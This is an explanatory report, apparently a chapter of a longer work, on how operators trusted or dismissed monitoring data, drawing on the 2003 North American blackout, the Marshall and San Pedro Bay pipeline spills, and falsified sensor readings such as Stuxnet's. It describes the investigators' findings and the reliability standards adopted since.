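| First line | 60 | 64 | −4 | 3.2 | 60 |
| Second line, near end | 20 | 32 | −12 | 7.7 | 40 |
| Second line, far end | 40 | 32 | 8 | 5.2 | 40 |
| Supply | 100 | 96 | 4 | 3.2 | 100 |

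The first fit is wrong for both lines because it spreads one meter's error over all four. To find the faulty reading, the software normalises each residual, dividing its size by the standard deviation it would have if the meters had only ordinary random errors. The table assumes a standard deviation of 2 MW for each meter's error. As *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes, the software removes the reading with the largest normalised residual if that residual is over a threshold, then runs the estimate again, repeating this until no reading fails.

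With a threshold of 3, all four readings fail, although three of them are correct, so the software removes only the worst one before it tries again. Once the reading of 20 is gone, the other three are exactly consistent with 60 and 40.

Another method minimises the sum of the residuals' absolute values instead of their squares. In this example it gives 60 and 40 straight away. *JuliaGrid* (2025), which describes an open-source estimation program, notes that this method is generally considered more robust and needs no separate test for bad data.

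Either method needs enough meters. Without the one at the far end, the remaining readings of 60, 20 and 100 are inconsistent by 20 MW, and least squares gives each of them a residual of 6.7 MW. The software can then detect an error but cannot identify the faulty meter. If the supply meter is missing too, the readings of 60 and 20 fit perfectly and the software cannot detect the error at all. Engineers call a measurement "critical" if the software cannot calculate the state of part of the grid without it, and *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) sets out the residual test for grids that have no such measurements. The far-end meter may belong to a neighbouring utility, so a utility that does not receive its neighbour's data may be unable to identify its own faulty meter. The test is also designed for accidental errors, and deliberately falsified readings can pass it if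 they are consistent with each other.

At MISO that day, the network model was wrong, and an error in the model can make correct readings look bad. Suppose two identical parallel lines share 100 MW and one trips. The meters correctly read 100 and 0 MW, but if the software still has both lines in service, it will fit 50 MW to each and show large residuals on both. *pandapower* (2017) describes another open-source program, which uses a test of the combined squared residuals that can reveal either bad readings or a network model that does not match them.

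### MISO's estimator, 12:15 to 4:04 p.m.

The most detailed account of the day is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At about 12:15 p.m., MISO's estimator produced a result with too large a mismatch. A line in the area of another utility, Cinergy, was out of service, but the model still showed it in service because nobody had yet linked the line's status to the model automatically.

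To track down the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the status and had a good estimate by 1:00, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

Staff discovered this at about 2:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. At 2:02 a tree had tripped the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which was in the area of PJM, the neighbouring coordinator. Its status did not reach MISO's model automatically either. At 3:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line included until about 3:29, when the operator phoned PJM to check.

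MISO's contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if each line or generator failed, depended on the estimator and next ran successfully at 3:41. Both programs were back in full automatic operation at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade began. The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line mattered because it left MISO without these programs. It had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid.

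MISO considered both programs still under development. Its fallback was a tool that monitored selected groups of lines, but the tool took outage information from a shared database that utilities did not have to update in real time. According to NERC's final report on the blackout, published in July 2004, accurate outage data would have let the tool identify a dangerous potential overload at FirstEnergy as early as 3:10.

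### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

FirstEnergy's operators were worried about low voltage, and from 1:13 p.m. one of them phoned power plants to ask for more voltage support. Staff at several plants said they were already at or near their limits. At 1:31 a 597 MW generator at the Eastlake plant shut down. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis to find out which further losses its system could withstand.

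The last valid alarm arrived at 2:14. The alarm program then got stuck while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. Nothing on the operators' screens showed that the program had stopped. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly correct data and sending it to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility.

The server running the alarm program failed at 2:41. Its functions, including the stuck program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed at 2:54. With both servers down, some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, and paper charts in the control room drew flat lines. Automatic pages had alerted the computer support staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08. They believed they had fixed the problem but did not check with the operators that alarms were working.

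NERC points out that operators would normally have seen scores of routine alarms in the more than 90 minutes before they suspected a failure. The lack of alarms should have made them suspicious, but they took it as a sign that all was well, as users of the rare-fault monitor in the earlier example might.

At 3:05 the grid could still have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 lines, generators and other elements. Then FirstEnergy began to lose its 345-kilovolt lines:

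| Time (p.m.) | Line | Loading when it tripped, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

All three lines were within their emergency ratings, although Star–South Canton was above its normal rating by the time it failed. They tripped because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines, and after the first, the failure of one more element could have pushed another line above its emergency rating. NERC's policies gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this, but its operators did not know that the first line had tripped.

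MISO's computers had received the breaker signals from the first trip but displayed them only as changes in breaker status, so staff had to look up which line the breakers belonged to. They found the trip in their log that evening.

### The phone calls

Star–South Canton had already touched a tree once, at 2:27, and had come back into service automatically. AEP owned part of this line, and its call five minutes later was one of many:

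| Time (p.m.) | Caller | Report | At FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | AEP | Star–South Canton tripped and reconnected | Operator has seen nothing at FirstEnergy's end |
| 3:19 | AEP | Equipment at the substation confirms the trip | Operator sees no problem because there were no alarms |
| 3:35 | Mansfield power plant | Voltage spikes | Operators start to think something is wrong, but not on their own grid |
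| 3:36 | MISO | Losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line | Hanna–Juniper had tripped four minutes earlier |
| 3:42 | Perry nuclear plant | Voltage swings; the plant may not stay connected | An operator tells computer support that nothing is updating |
| 3:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree has caused a fault on Eastlake–Juniper | Operator can see power flowing on that line; the fault was on Hanna–Juniper |
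| 3:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton is out; other lines are overloaded | Operators recognise that the line is out |
| 3:56 | PJM | Sammis–Star appears overloaded | Operator thinks AEP "must have lost some major stuff" |

The first dismissal is fairly easy to understand, because the line had come back into service and at 3:20 AEP itself decided to treat its substation's data as a fluke. But checking would have taken little effort. NERC found that displays in the control room still worked well enough to show the Harding–Chamberlin outage shortly after 3:05, if the operators had known to look.

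By 3:36 the operators had much less reason to trust their screens. AEP, two power plants and MISO, using different instruments, had all reported trouble, while the operators believed all was well largely because they relied on one alarm program. If they had put the reports together, they might have suspected the program. But the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those watching the transmission lines, each kept a separate handwritten log, and they rarely told each other what callers had reported. The control room also had no wall map showing which lines were in service.

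NERC argues that with a working estimator, MISO could have warned FirstEnergy of the danger soon after 3:05, in time for both to act. This is plausible, but when MISO phoned with a specific warning at 3:36, FirstEnergy took no action to relieve the grid. An earlier warning would have given the operators another half hour, but they would still have had to believe it over what their own screens showed.

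People who agreed on how much power a line was carrying could still have disagreed about whether the flow was dangerous. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for its Sammis–Star line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been within FirstEnergy's limit but about 12 per cent above the limit used by the other three. The investigators could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged.

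### Authority to cut load

Operators at FirstEnergy, MISO and the other organisations had the authority to cut off customers in an emergency. NERC's policies, which were then voluntary, also gave them a responsibility to do so if necessary. The Task Force concluded that they did not use this authority because they either did not know enough about conditions on the grid or did not understand them.

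MISO's position was less clear. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, and in its list of causes the Task Force says that MISO therefore lacked the necessary authority over FirstEnergy, but should have ordered it to make its grid safe anyway. A coordinator unsure of its right to give orders might well hesitate to order a blackout of part of Cleveland, but the question hardly arose that day because MISO did not see the danger clearly until it was almost too late.

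FirstEnergy was also poorly equipped to cut load fast, because it had few breakers that operators could open remotely. Its emergency plan was designed for energy shortages and relied on staff travelling to substations to rotate outages among customers. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. At about 3:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

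AEP and PJM saw an overload on the Star–South Canton line and tried a milder remedy than cutting load. At 3:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW reduction in scheduled power transfers between regions. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, but the line failed six minutes after the request. Even with more time, the reduction would have helped little, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only cutting load around Cleveland would have relieved the line enough.

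The investigators modelled what such cuts could have achieved:

| Load cut around Cleveland and Akron | Voltage at the Star substation | Line loading, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:41, none | 91.7% | Star–South Canton: 91% |
| Before 3:41, 500 MW | 95.6% | 87% |
| Before 3:41, 1,000 MW | 96.6% | 81% |
| Before 4:06, none | 90.8% | Sammis–Star: 120% |
| Before 4:06, 1,500 MW | 95.9% | 101% |

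The early cuts might not have kept Star–South Canton in service, because that line was already touching a tree. But the modelling indicates that they would have prevented the loss of Sammis–Star, which started the cascade. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of load before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 MW in the affected area.

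The deadline for the cut is uncertain. The report suggests elsewhere that by 3:46 even a large cut may have been too late. The amount needed also grew quickly as more lines failed, so an operator who waited for certainty would have had to cut more.

Operators who cut load in time also risk looking as if they caused an unnecessary outage. The Task Force recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators and their companies from lawsuits when they follow approved guidelines for cutting load. It also wanted them to state publicly that such cuts are not a sign of failure. It thought fear of lawsuits or retaliation might make operators hesitate in future, but did not blame such fear for the 14 August blackout.

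### Relays and automatic load shedding

At 4:05:57 p.m. Sammis–Star disconnected without anyone deciding that it should. The relays protecting such a line continuously calculate:

apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current

A short circuit draws a large current and lowers the voltage, so the ratio of voltage to current drops. If it stays below a set value for long enough, the relay opens the breakers. Each relay has three zones. The first covers 80 per cent of the line and acts without delay. The second reaches slightly beyond the line's end and has a short delay. The third covers faults well beyond the line and has a longer delay, as a backup in case other relays fail.

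There was no short circuit on Sammis–Star. In the investigators' model, voltage at Star was 90.8 per cent of normal and the current was 120 per cent of the line's rating. The ratio of voltage to current was therefore about 76 per cent (0.908 ÷ 1.2) of its value at normal voltage and rated current, low enough for the relay's third zone to respond as if there were a distant fault. The relay worked as designed, but it could not distinguish a heavy overload from a fault.

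A later NERC standard bars relays from tripping below 150 per cent loading. Under that standard, Sammis–Star should have stayed connected at this point. This would have given operators more time, but it would not have removed the danger, because overloaded lines heat up and sag. Several of FirstEnergy's 138-kilovolt lines had already sagged into trees or other wires.

The cascade lasted seven minutes and was over by about 4:13. In that time more than 508 generating units shut down, and the third zones of other relays helped spread the failure by disconnecting overloaded lines. The Task Force believes people cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

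Under-voltage load shedding automatically disconnects blocks of customers in a city to save the rest of the grid when local voltage stays too low for several seconds, typically at about 89 to 92 per cent of normal. It was optional, and there was none around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force thought a scheme able to cut 1,500 MW there might have prevented the cascade. Voltage at Star was 90.8 per cent, so a scheme set to act there at 92 per cent would have cut load before the Sammis–Star line tripped, but one set at 89 per cent would not.

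NERC's rules already required under-frequency load shedding, which automatically cuts load when the grid's frequency falls too low. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds generation. In much of the Northeast, the equipment starts cutting load at 59.3 cycles per second. On 14 August it cut roughly 25,000 MW across the affected regions, and fast automatic cuts helped keep most of New England supplied. Elsewhere the cuts often failed to bring demand back into balance with generation, partly because protective systems had shut down many generators before the cuts could take effect. The investigators doubted that some of these shutdowns were necessary.

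These devices belong to the "act alone" grade of permission. Engineers decide in advance when the devices should act, so nobody has to recognise the emergency, decide to black out a district or get a neighbour's agreement. The devices also measure conditions locally, so the failures of MISO's estimator and FirstEnergy's alarms did not affect them. But they rely on only a few measurements, and the relay on Sammis–Star had no information about the wider grid that could have ruled out a fault.

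### Mandatory standards

The investigators identified seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards. Their most important recommendation was to make such standards compulsory, with penalties. In the United States, NERC now writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under the Federal Power Act. FERC published its rule on the first mandatory set in the Federal Register (2007). In *Order No. 817* (2015), it approved a revision that divided operating responsibilities more precisely.

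NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires each company that runs part of the transmission grid to maintain its reliability, by acting itself or by instructing others. Local distribution companies and generating companies must obey those instructions, with the same narrow exceptions that applied to Entergy in 2025. The duty to act falls on the company, not the individual operator. The standard does not contain the legal protection for operators that the Task Force wanted from legislators and regulators.

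The standard does name the operators on shift in one requirement, under which their employer must give them authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. This would help prevent computer staff from working on the alarms without the operators' knowledge, although an urgent restart of a failed server might not count as planned maintenance.

Several other requirements correspond closely to what went wrong in 2003:

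| Problem on 14 August 2003 | Current requirement in TOP-001-6 |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy did not check what the next failure would do | Assess the grid in real time at least every 30 minutes |
| MISO did not know that FirstEnergy's alarms had failed | Tell the coordinator about unplanned outages of monitoring tools lasting 30 minutes or more |
| FirstEnergy and its neighbours used different line ratings | If operating limits differ, use the most restrictive |
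| Companies lacked the status of lines outside their areas | Obtain and use the outside data they identify as necessary |

The 30-minute interval is longer than the 27 minutes that passed between the first and second line trips in 2003. A company that completed an assessment at 3:04 could have complied with the rule and still not detected the first trip until after the second.

NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)*, one of two further standards on data and alarms, applies to regional coordinators such as MISO. Coordinators must have criteria for the quality of real-time data, show that quality to their operators, and address problems with the data's supplier when poor quality affects an assessment. They must do much the same for the quality of their analysis. They must also have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails.

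The companion standard, TOP-010, covers the companies that run transmission grids and those that balance supply and demand. FERC's 2016 order on the two proposals described their requirements on data quality and alarm monitoring as identical. With such a monitor, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the failure soon after 2:14, about 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. They could then have checked their other displays manually and taken AEP's calls more seriously.

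These rules set no minimum accuracy for data. Each coordinator writes its own criteria, so the protection depends on how well it chooses them. The wording also does not require the alarm monitor to run on separate equipment, and a monitor on the same server as the alarms could fail with them. The rules on analysis apply to any type of software, so they would also cover an AI program used in these assessments. NERC has since published its views on AI.

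NERC's board adopted the standards in May 2016, and FERC approved them that September, 13 years after the blackout. NERC's petition lists the blackout report among the documents NERC considered, along with a 2008 report on real-time tools and one on a 2011 outage in the Southwest. FERC also ordered NERC to raise the risk rating for violations of the data-quality rule from medium to high, which led to the versions marked "(i)".

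The energy regulator in New Brunswick, Canada (NBEUB) still lists IRO-018-1(i) on its *Reliability Standards* page, which includes changes from July 2026. Current changes to the standards mainly concern which data companies must supply. Two revised standards on this, TOP-003-8 and IRO-010-6, are due to take effect in Ontario in April 2029, according to *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) from IESO, the province's grid manager.

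NERC is already working on the next version, TOP-003-9. Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, a presentation for PJM, reports that a ballot on it ran from 22 July to 7 August 2026. The project aims to extend real-time monitoring to solar farms, batteries and other plants that connect through power electronics, both individually and in aggregate. It would also cover the combined effect of small generators on local networks. Transmission operators cannot see many of these generators individually.

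## 2010 to 2021: pipeline controllers who discounted leak alarms

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who lost their alarms in 2003 without noticing, operators in a pipeline control room in Edmonton, Canada, had working alarms in July 2010. These operators, called controllers in the pipeline industry, explained the alarms away for 17 hours while oil from a burst pipe flowed towards a river in Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has since described similar decisions in two offshore spills.

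### How software detects a leak

Controllers start and stop pumps along a pipeline and watch its pressures and flows through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from remote equipment. Computational leak detection uses the same readings to look for missing oil:

imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

The last term accounts for changes in pressure and temperature, which alter how much oil the pipe holds. If the pipe isn't leaking, the imbalance stays close to zero, apart from small meter errors.

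Small leaks take longer to trigger an alarm. Suppose the software alerts the controller if 2,000 gallons go missing in five minutes or 5,000 in two hours. A leak of 1,000 gallons a minute loses 5,000 gallons in five minutes and sets off the first alarm. A leak of 50 gallons a minute loses only 250 in that time, but it loses 6,000 in two hours and sets off the second.

The method works poorly if the pipe is not full of liquid. Where the pressure drops low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. When the pumps restart, oil fills the gap before it flows on to the far end. Until the gap is full, more oil goes in than comes out, and the pressure beyond the gap stays low, as it would with a leak.

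Unlike a leak, a gap eventually fills up:

time to fill the gap = volume of the gap ÷ (flow in − flow out)

If 6,000 gallons a minute enter a pipeline and 1,000 leave it, a gap of 60,000 gallons fills in 12 minutes. If the imbalance lasts much longer, either the gap was larger than estimated or oil is escaping.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Line 6B, a 30-inch pipe owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, carried crude oil across Michigan. It burst in a wetland near the town of Marshall as a controller was shutting it down for a planned ten-hour stop. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) gives this sequence, in Michigan time:

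| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts; the Marshall pump station shuts down automatically and three alarms appear |
| 6:03 p.m. | The leak detection software has raised its most serious alarm |
| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst attributes the alarm to column separation |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services |
| 26 July, 4:04–5:03 a.m. | First restart; more leak alarms |
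| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Second restart; more leak alarms |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Controllers close valves on both sides of the break |

About 843,000 gallons (20,000 barrels) escaped, and staff had pumped 81 per cent of it into the broken pipe during the two restarts. The clean-up had cost $767 million by October 2011.

The controllers stopped worrying when the first leak alarm cleared within minutes, although these alarms clear whenever the oil stops flowing, whether or not the pipe is intact. The controller on the next shift heard about the planned restart but not about the alarms. Enbridge did not require a written record of shift handovers.

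The analysts' job was to help controllers interpret leak alarms. On the morning of the restarts, the analyst on duty had some reason to doubt the software. Enbridge had closed valves at another station for an inspection, and the leak detection model did not account for the closed valves until the analyst corrected it. Enbridge's flowchart for analysts also treated the software as unreliable whenever it showed column separation.

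But if an alarm is unreliable, there may still be a leak. Under the flowchart, the analyst should have reported that the software was unreliable and left the decision to start the line to the controller. Instead, when a shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it false, treating a lack of evidence as a finding that the pipe was sound.

Other readings did not depend on the leak detection model. Pressure just beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch (psi) during the restarts. At about 5 a.m. the controller reported pumping in some 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. A shift lead had estimated that the gap would fill in 20 minutes, which at that rate would take at most 132,000 gallons. If the rate had held for the whole hour, about 325,000 gallons would have been missing, or about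 80 per cent of the oil pumped in. One of Enbridge's procedures treated a shortfall above 10 per cent as a confirmed leak.

The location also made column separation unlikely, because it usually occurs at changes in elevation and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Staff often saw column separation on other pipelines, but that experience was a poor guide to Line 6B, whose records listed only three such alarms in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.

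### Who could stop the line

Controllers had the final authority to stop the flow and, according to the NTSB, could do so without fear of repercussions. The grid operators who could have cut load in 2003 also had permission to act.

The procedures, however, required staff to get approval from the on-call supervisor or regional management before restarting only if they judged the alarm valid. The analyst's opinion could therefore determine whether anyone more senior had to review the decision. Before the second restart, a shift lead did call the supervisor, who deferred to the analyst and said to try again. The analyst later told investigators that it was the controller's job to work out from the pressures whether there was a leak.

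Enbridge required controllers to shut the line down if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The company had adopted this rule after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, when staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. Like MISO's practice of treating an unsolved study as a predicted cascade, the rule required staff to assume the worst when time ran out.

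By 2010, controllers had grown used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. A draft procedure also let them start counting the ten minutes only after the time they expected to need to fill a known gap. A shift lead used this draft during the first restart, although Enbridge had not approved it. Controllers thus treated the supposed column separation as a reason to keep pumping before anyone had ruled out a leak.

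Several people suspected a leak. The controller who restarted the line said during the first attempt that it might be leaking, and after the second that "something about this feels wrong". The controller at the receiving terminal told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst. On the next shift, a controller found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop in the data and told a shift lead. The other shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager saw no need, because nobody had phoned to report oil, and was willing to allow a third start.

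People had been phoning emergency services about the smell since the previous evening. Firefighters had searched with combustible-gas detectors, which were unlikely to register oil unless very close to it. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated, and did not contact Enbridge. The controllers also had no evidence from the site, because they had not asked anyone near Marshall to check.

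The NTSB blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge for the rupture and the prolonged release. Controllers, analysts and supervisors had never trained together, and only the controllers had to requalify regularly. After the accident, Enbridge barred controllers and supervisors from overriding approved procedures and began documenting shift handovers. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, which stops them from proposing restarts but still gives them no way to report that they don't know.

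### Eight alarms in San Pedro Bay

On 1 October 2021, an underwater pipeline began leaking off Huntington Beach, California. Two container ships had dragged their anchors across it during a storm that January, and nobody had told the pipeline company, Beta Offshore. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* describes how controllers on an offshore platform responded to eight leak alarms over more than 13 hours.

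The first alarm sounded at 4:10 p.m. Beta's procedure, written in bold red letters, required controllers to shut the pipeline down if the system indicated a leak and to isolate it by closing valves at three locations. Instead, the controllers left a pump running for another hour. They then stopped and restarted pumping seven times, and each restart set off a new alarm within 10 to 17 minutes.

The controllers had several reasons to think the leak alarms were false. A fault in a separator that afternoon had filled the pipeline with a mixture that was about half water, compared with the usual 0.5 per cent. They had also been receiving alarms about lost communication with the shore all day, and one controller assumed the leak alarm was part of the same problem. The NTSB later compared the two kinds of alarm and found no correlation.

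The software also wrongly placed the leak at mile 0, on the platform. Staff looked there, found no oil, and became more confident that the alarm was wrong. The software estimated a leak's position from pressure meters at the two ends of the line, about 17 miles apart, and its estimates were less accurate for small leaks.

They made several other checks during the night:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
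| Restarted the leak detection software | Alarm returned 10 minutes after pumping resumed |
| Switched to another flow meter | Alarm returned 11 minutes after pumping resumed |
| Compared volumes by hand for two hours | 16–20 barrels an hour missing |
| Sent a boat along the route in the dark | Crew saw no oil; alarm returned 17 minutes after pumping resumed |

The first two checks made a software or meter fault less likely, and the third produced direct evidence of missing oil. But staff seem to have given more weight to the boat crew, who were searching for oil on black water with a spotlight and flashlights. The controllers stopped pumping for the last time at 6:04 a.m., and at 8:09 the same boat's crew found a slick in daylight.

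An estimated 588 barrels leaked. The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), calculated that only about 34 had escaped five minutes after the first alarm. A prompt shutdown would have prevented most of the spill, although some oil would have drained before staff could relieve the pressure.

As at Marshall, outsiders noticed the spill first. A passing ship's crew reported a slick to the Coast Guard at 6:30 p.m., and a satellite image taken at 6:58 showed a possible one. Both reports reached the National Response Center, which takes spill reports for the federal government, but it did not pass them to Beta and had no duty to do so. Nobody knew then where the oil was coming from. A call to nearby pipeline companies might have changed how the controllers interpreted their third alarm, at about 7:15.

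### What the rules require

A 2005 NTSB study found that controllers had been slow to recognise the leak in ten of 13 pipeline accidents. Congress then ordered new rules for control rooms, which PHMSA issued in 2009. Companies had until August 2011 to comply with most of them, so the rules were not yet fully in force when the Marshall spill happened.

Section 195.446 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each oil pipeline company to define in writing what its controllers may decide and what they must do in abnormal conditions and emergencies. The company must also define the role and qualifications of anyone else who may direct or overrule them. PHMSA added this second requirement in 2017, along with a requirement that controllers train with the people they work with. Both additions address what went wrong between the controllers, analyst and supervisor at Marshall. The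 rule still leaves each company to set the limits of its controllers' authority, and does not itself give them the final say.

The rule requires companies to review safety-related alarms every month and identify false ones. Beta's procedure included such a review, yet its controllers still expected false alarms. The rule also requires training on abnormal conditions, using a simulator or another exercise. Beta's controllers had no simulator and no formal training on the leak detection system, and the company could not produce records of any annual shutdown exercise for the previous five years.

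To limit fatigue, companies must schedule enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep and cap working hours, with exceptions for emergencies. Before the leak in San Pedro Bay, the day controller had worked 18 hours because wildfires delayed a colleague, then slept for about two and a half hours. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably affected this controller but blamed the response to the alarms on poor training. The night controller, who was awake and helping when the first alarm sounded, agreed with the response.

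PHMSA's 2022 rule on rupture-mitigation valves requires a company that has identified a rupture to close the valves needed to isolate it as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes at most. The 30-minute limit applies mainly to larger onshore pipelines built or substantially replaced since April 2023, so it would not have covered the pipeline in San Pedro Bay.

The 30 minutes run from when the company identifies the rupture, not from the first warning signs. At Marshall, Enbridge closed the valves one minute after the gas worker's call, so it would have met this limit despite the 17 hours that passed before the call. The rule also requires companies to follow up signs of a possible rupture, including an unexpected or unexplained pressure loss of more than 10 per cent within 15 minutes. The pressure at Marshall fell much further than that, but the staff thought they had an explanation, so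 even this requirement depends on how readily a company accepts an explanation.

### Better detection and its limits

After its 2005 study, the NTSB recommended computer-based leak detection on all oil pipelines unless an engineering analysis showed a line did not need it. Line 6B had such a system, and it raised an alarm within five minutes of the rupture, so making it more sensitive would not have stopped the restarts.

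In 2010, controllers at Enbridge called analysts about leak alarms an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 times a year. One analyst estimated that three in five calls were due to column separation. Few of the controllers and shift leads had ever experienced a rupture, so nearly every alarm they remembered had been harmless. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, warns in its leak detection guidance that too many alarms damage a system's credibility and can lead to complacency.

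Detection that helps controllers tell a leak from other causes of an alarm is more promising. After the spill, Enbridge installed more flow meters on Line 6B, which divide it into shorter sections and make the calculation more accurate. In San Pedro Bay, staff might not have searched the platform if the system had located the leak correctly. *Leaking California oil pipe's safeguards not fully working* (Melley and Brown) reports that Beta told regulators in a filing that its leak detection system was not fully functional. The system still raised eight alarms, and Beta's procedure required controllers to shut down and isolate the line after the first.

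A third spill better supports the case for detection. On 15 November 2023, an underwater pipeline owned by Third Coast Infrastructure began leaking off Louisiana and released about 1.1 million gallons, more than at Marshall. According to NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the SCADA readings indicated a leak for more than 11 hours but set off no leak alarm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that the controller noticed a change in pressure about 45 minutes into the shift. Less oil was leaving the pipeline than entering it, and by about 12:30 a.m. none was leaving. The company took nearly 13 hours to shut down the pipeline.

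An alarm might have prompted an earlier decision, but the controller had already seen the discrepancy and was unsure whether the data were accurate. The NTSB called the failure to shut down an inappropriate response and compared it with Marshall and San Pedro Bay. It also thinks leak detection tools can reduce such uncertainty. Third Coast has since added a leak alarm, with a tolerance based on past flow patterns, and included leak detection in its control room procedures and training.

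These cases cannot show how often controllers catch leaks in time, because the NTSB tends to investigate accidents with serious consequences. But in both Marshall and San Pedro Bay, the software detected the leak many hours before anyone closed the valves, and people outside the control room finally confirmed the leak.

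## 2001 to 2026: falsified readings, secrecy rules and reports held for approval

The controllers at Marshall and in San Pedro Bay had accurate readings but explained them away. Operators can also receive falsified readings. Since 2001, US authorities have tried to make attacks on the grid harder by restricting detailed information about it, but people and software with a legitimate need for that information may not get it. The harm can be far greater if officials also control what others may report, as they did in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak.

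### Readings that agree with each other

In the earlier example of one supply feeding two lines, the state estimator detected the meter that read 20 MW instead of 40 because its reading was inconsistent with the other three. Accidental errors can usually be detected this way because a fault in one meter does not change the readings of the others.

Suppose instead that all four readings are half the true values, at 30, 20, 20 and 50 MW. The readings for the two lines still add up to the supply reading, those at both ends of the second line still match, and every residual is zero. The operator sees a lightly loaded grid, but the lines are carrying twice the power shown. The estimator can check only whether the readings are consistent with each other, so it cannot detect that they are false.

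*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the example of a limit on residuals set so that 5 per cent of sound sets of readings fail. An estimator that runs every five minutes would then flag about 14 sound sets a day. Lowering the limit would flag more sound sets and still pass the four false readings.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found the same weakness with the full equations for alternating current and call for defences beyond consistency tests. Additional physical constraints can help. In the cycle-space paper, constraints derived from the loops in a network separated normal from falsified readings better than methods that only learn patterns from data. But if false readings satisfy every constraint, operators need evidence from outside the affected system,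 such as a separate meter or a person at the substation.

### Stuxnet and the 2015 attack in Ukraine

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), an analysis by a specialist in control-system security, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them during the attack. The control room screens therefore showed normal readings, and the alarm programs detected nothing wrong because they used the same values.

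Staff could also blame broken centrifuges on routine failure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who said that up to 10 per cent of these machines could fail in a year. At that rate, a hall of 3,000 would lose about 25 a month without sabotage. Some time between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem hit at least 11 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) in one part of the plant. The likely cause was a later version of Stuxnet that changed the centrifuges' speed.

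At Marshall, controllers also blamed a familiar fault, but their pressure and volume readings contradicted that explanation. An attack that falsifies the readings removes this evidence. Langner thinks that people who recommended antivirus software, security patches and isolation from outside networks in response to Stuxnet had misunderstood the attack. These measures may keep an intruder out, but they do not help an operator decide whether to trust the readings on a screen after a break-in.

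Accounts of the attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 describe operators losing their view of the system rather than seeing false readings. Attackers got into three distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). Nearly 225,000 consumers lost power, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

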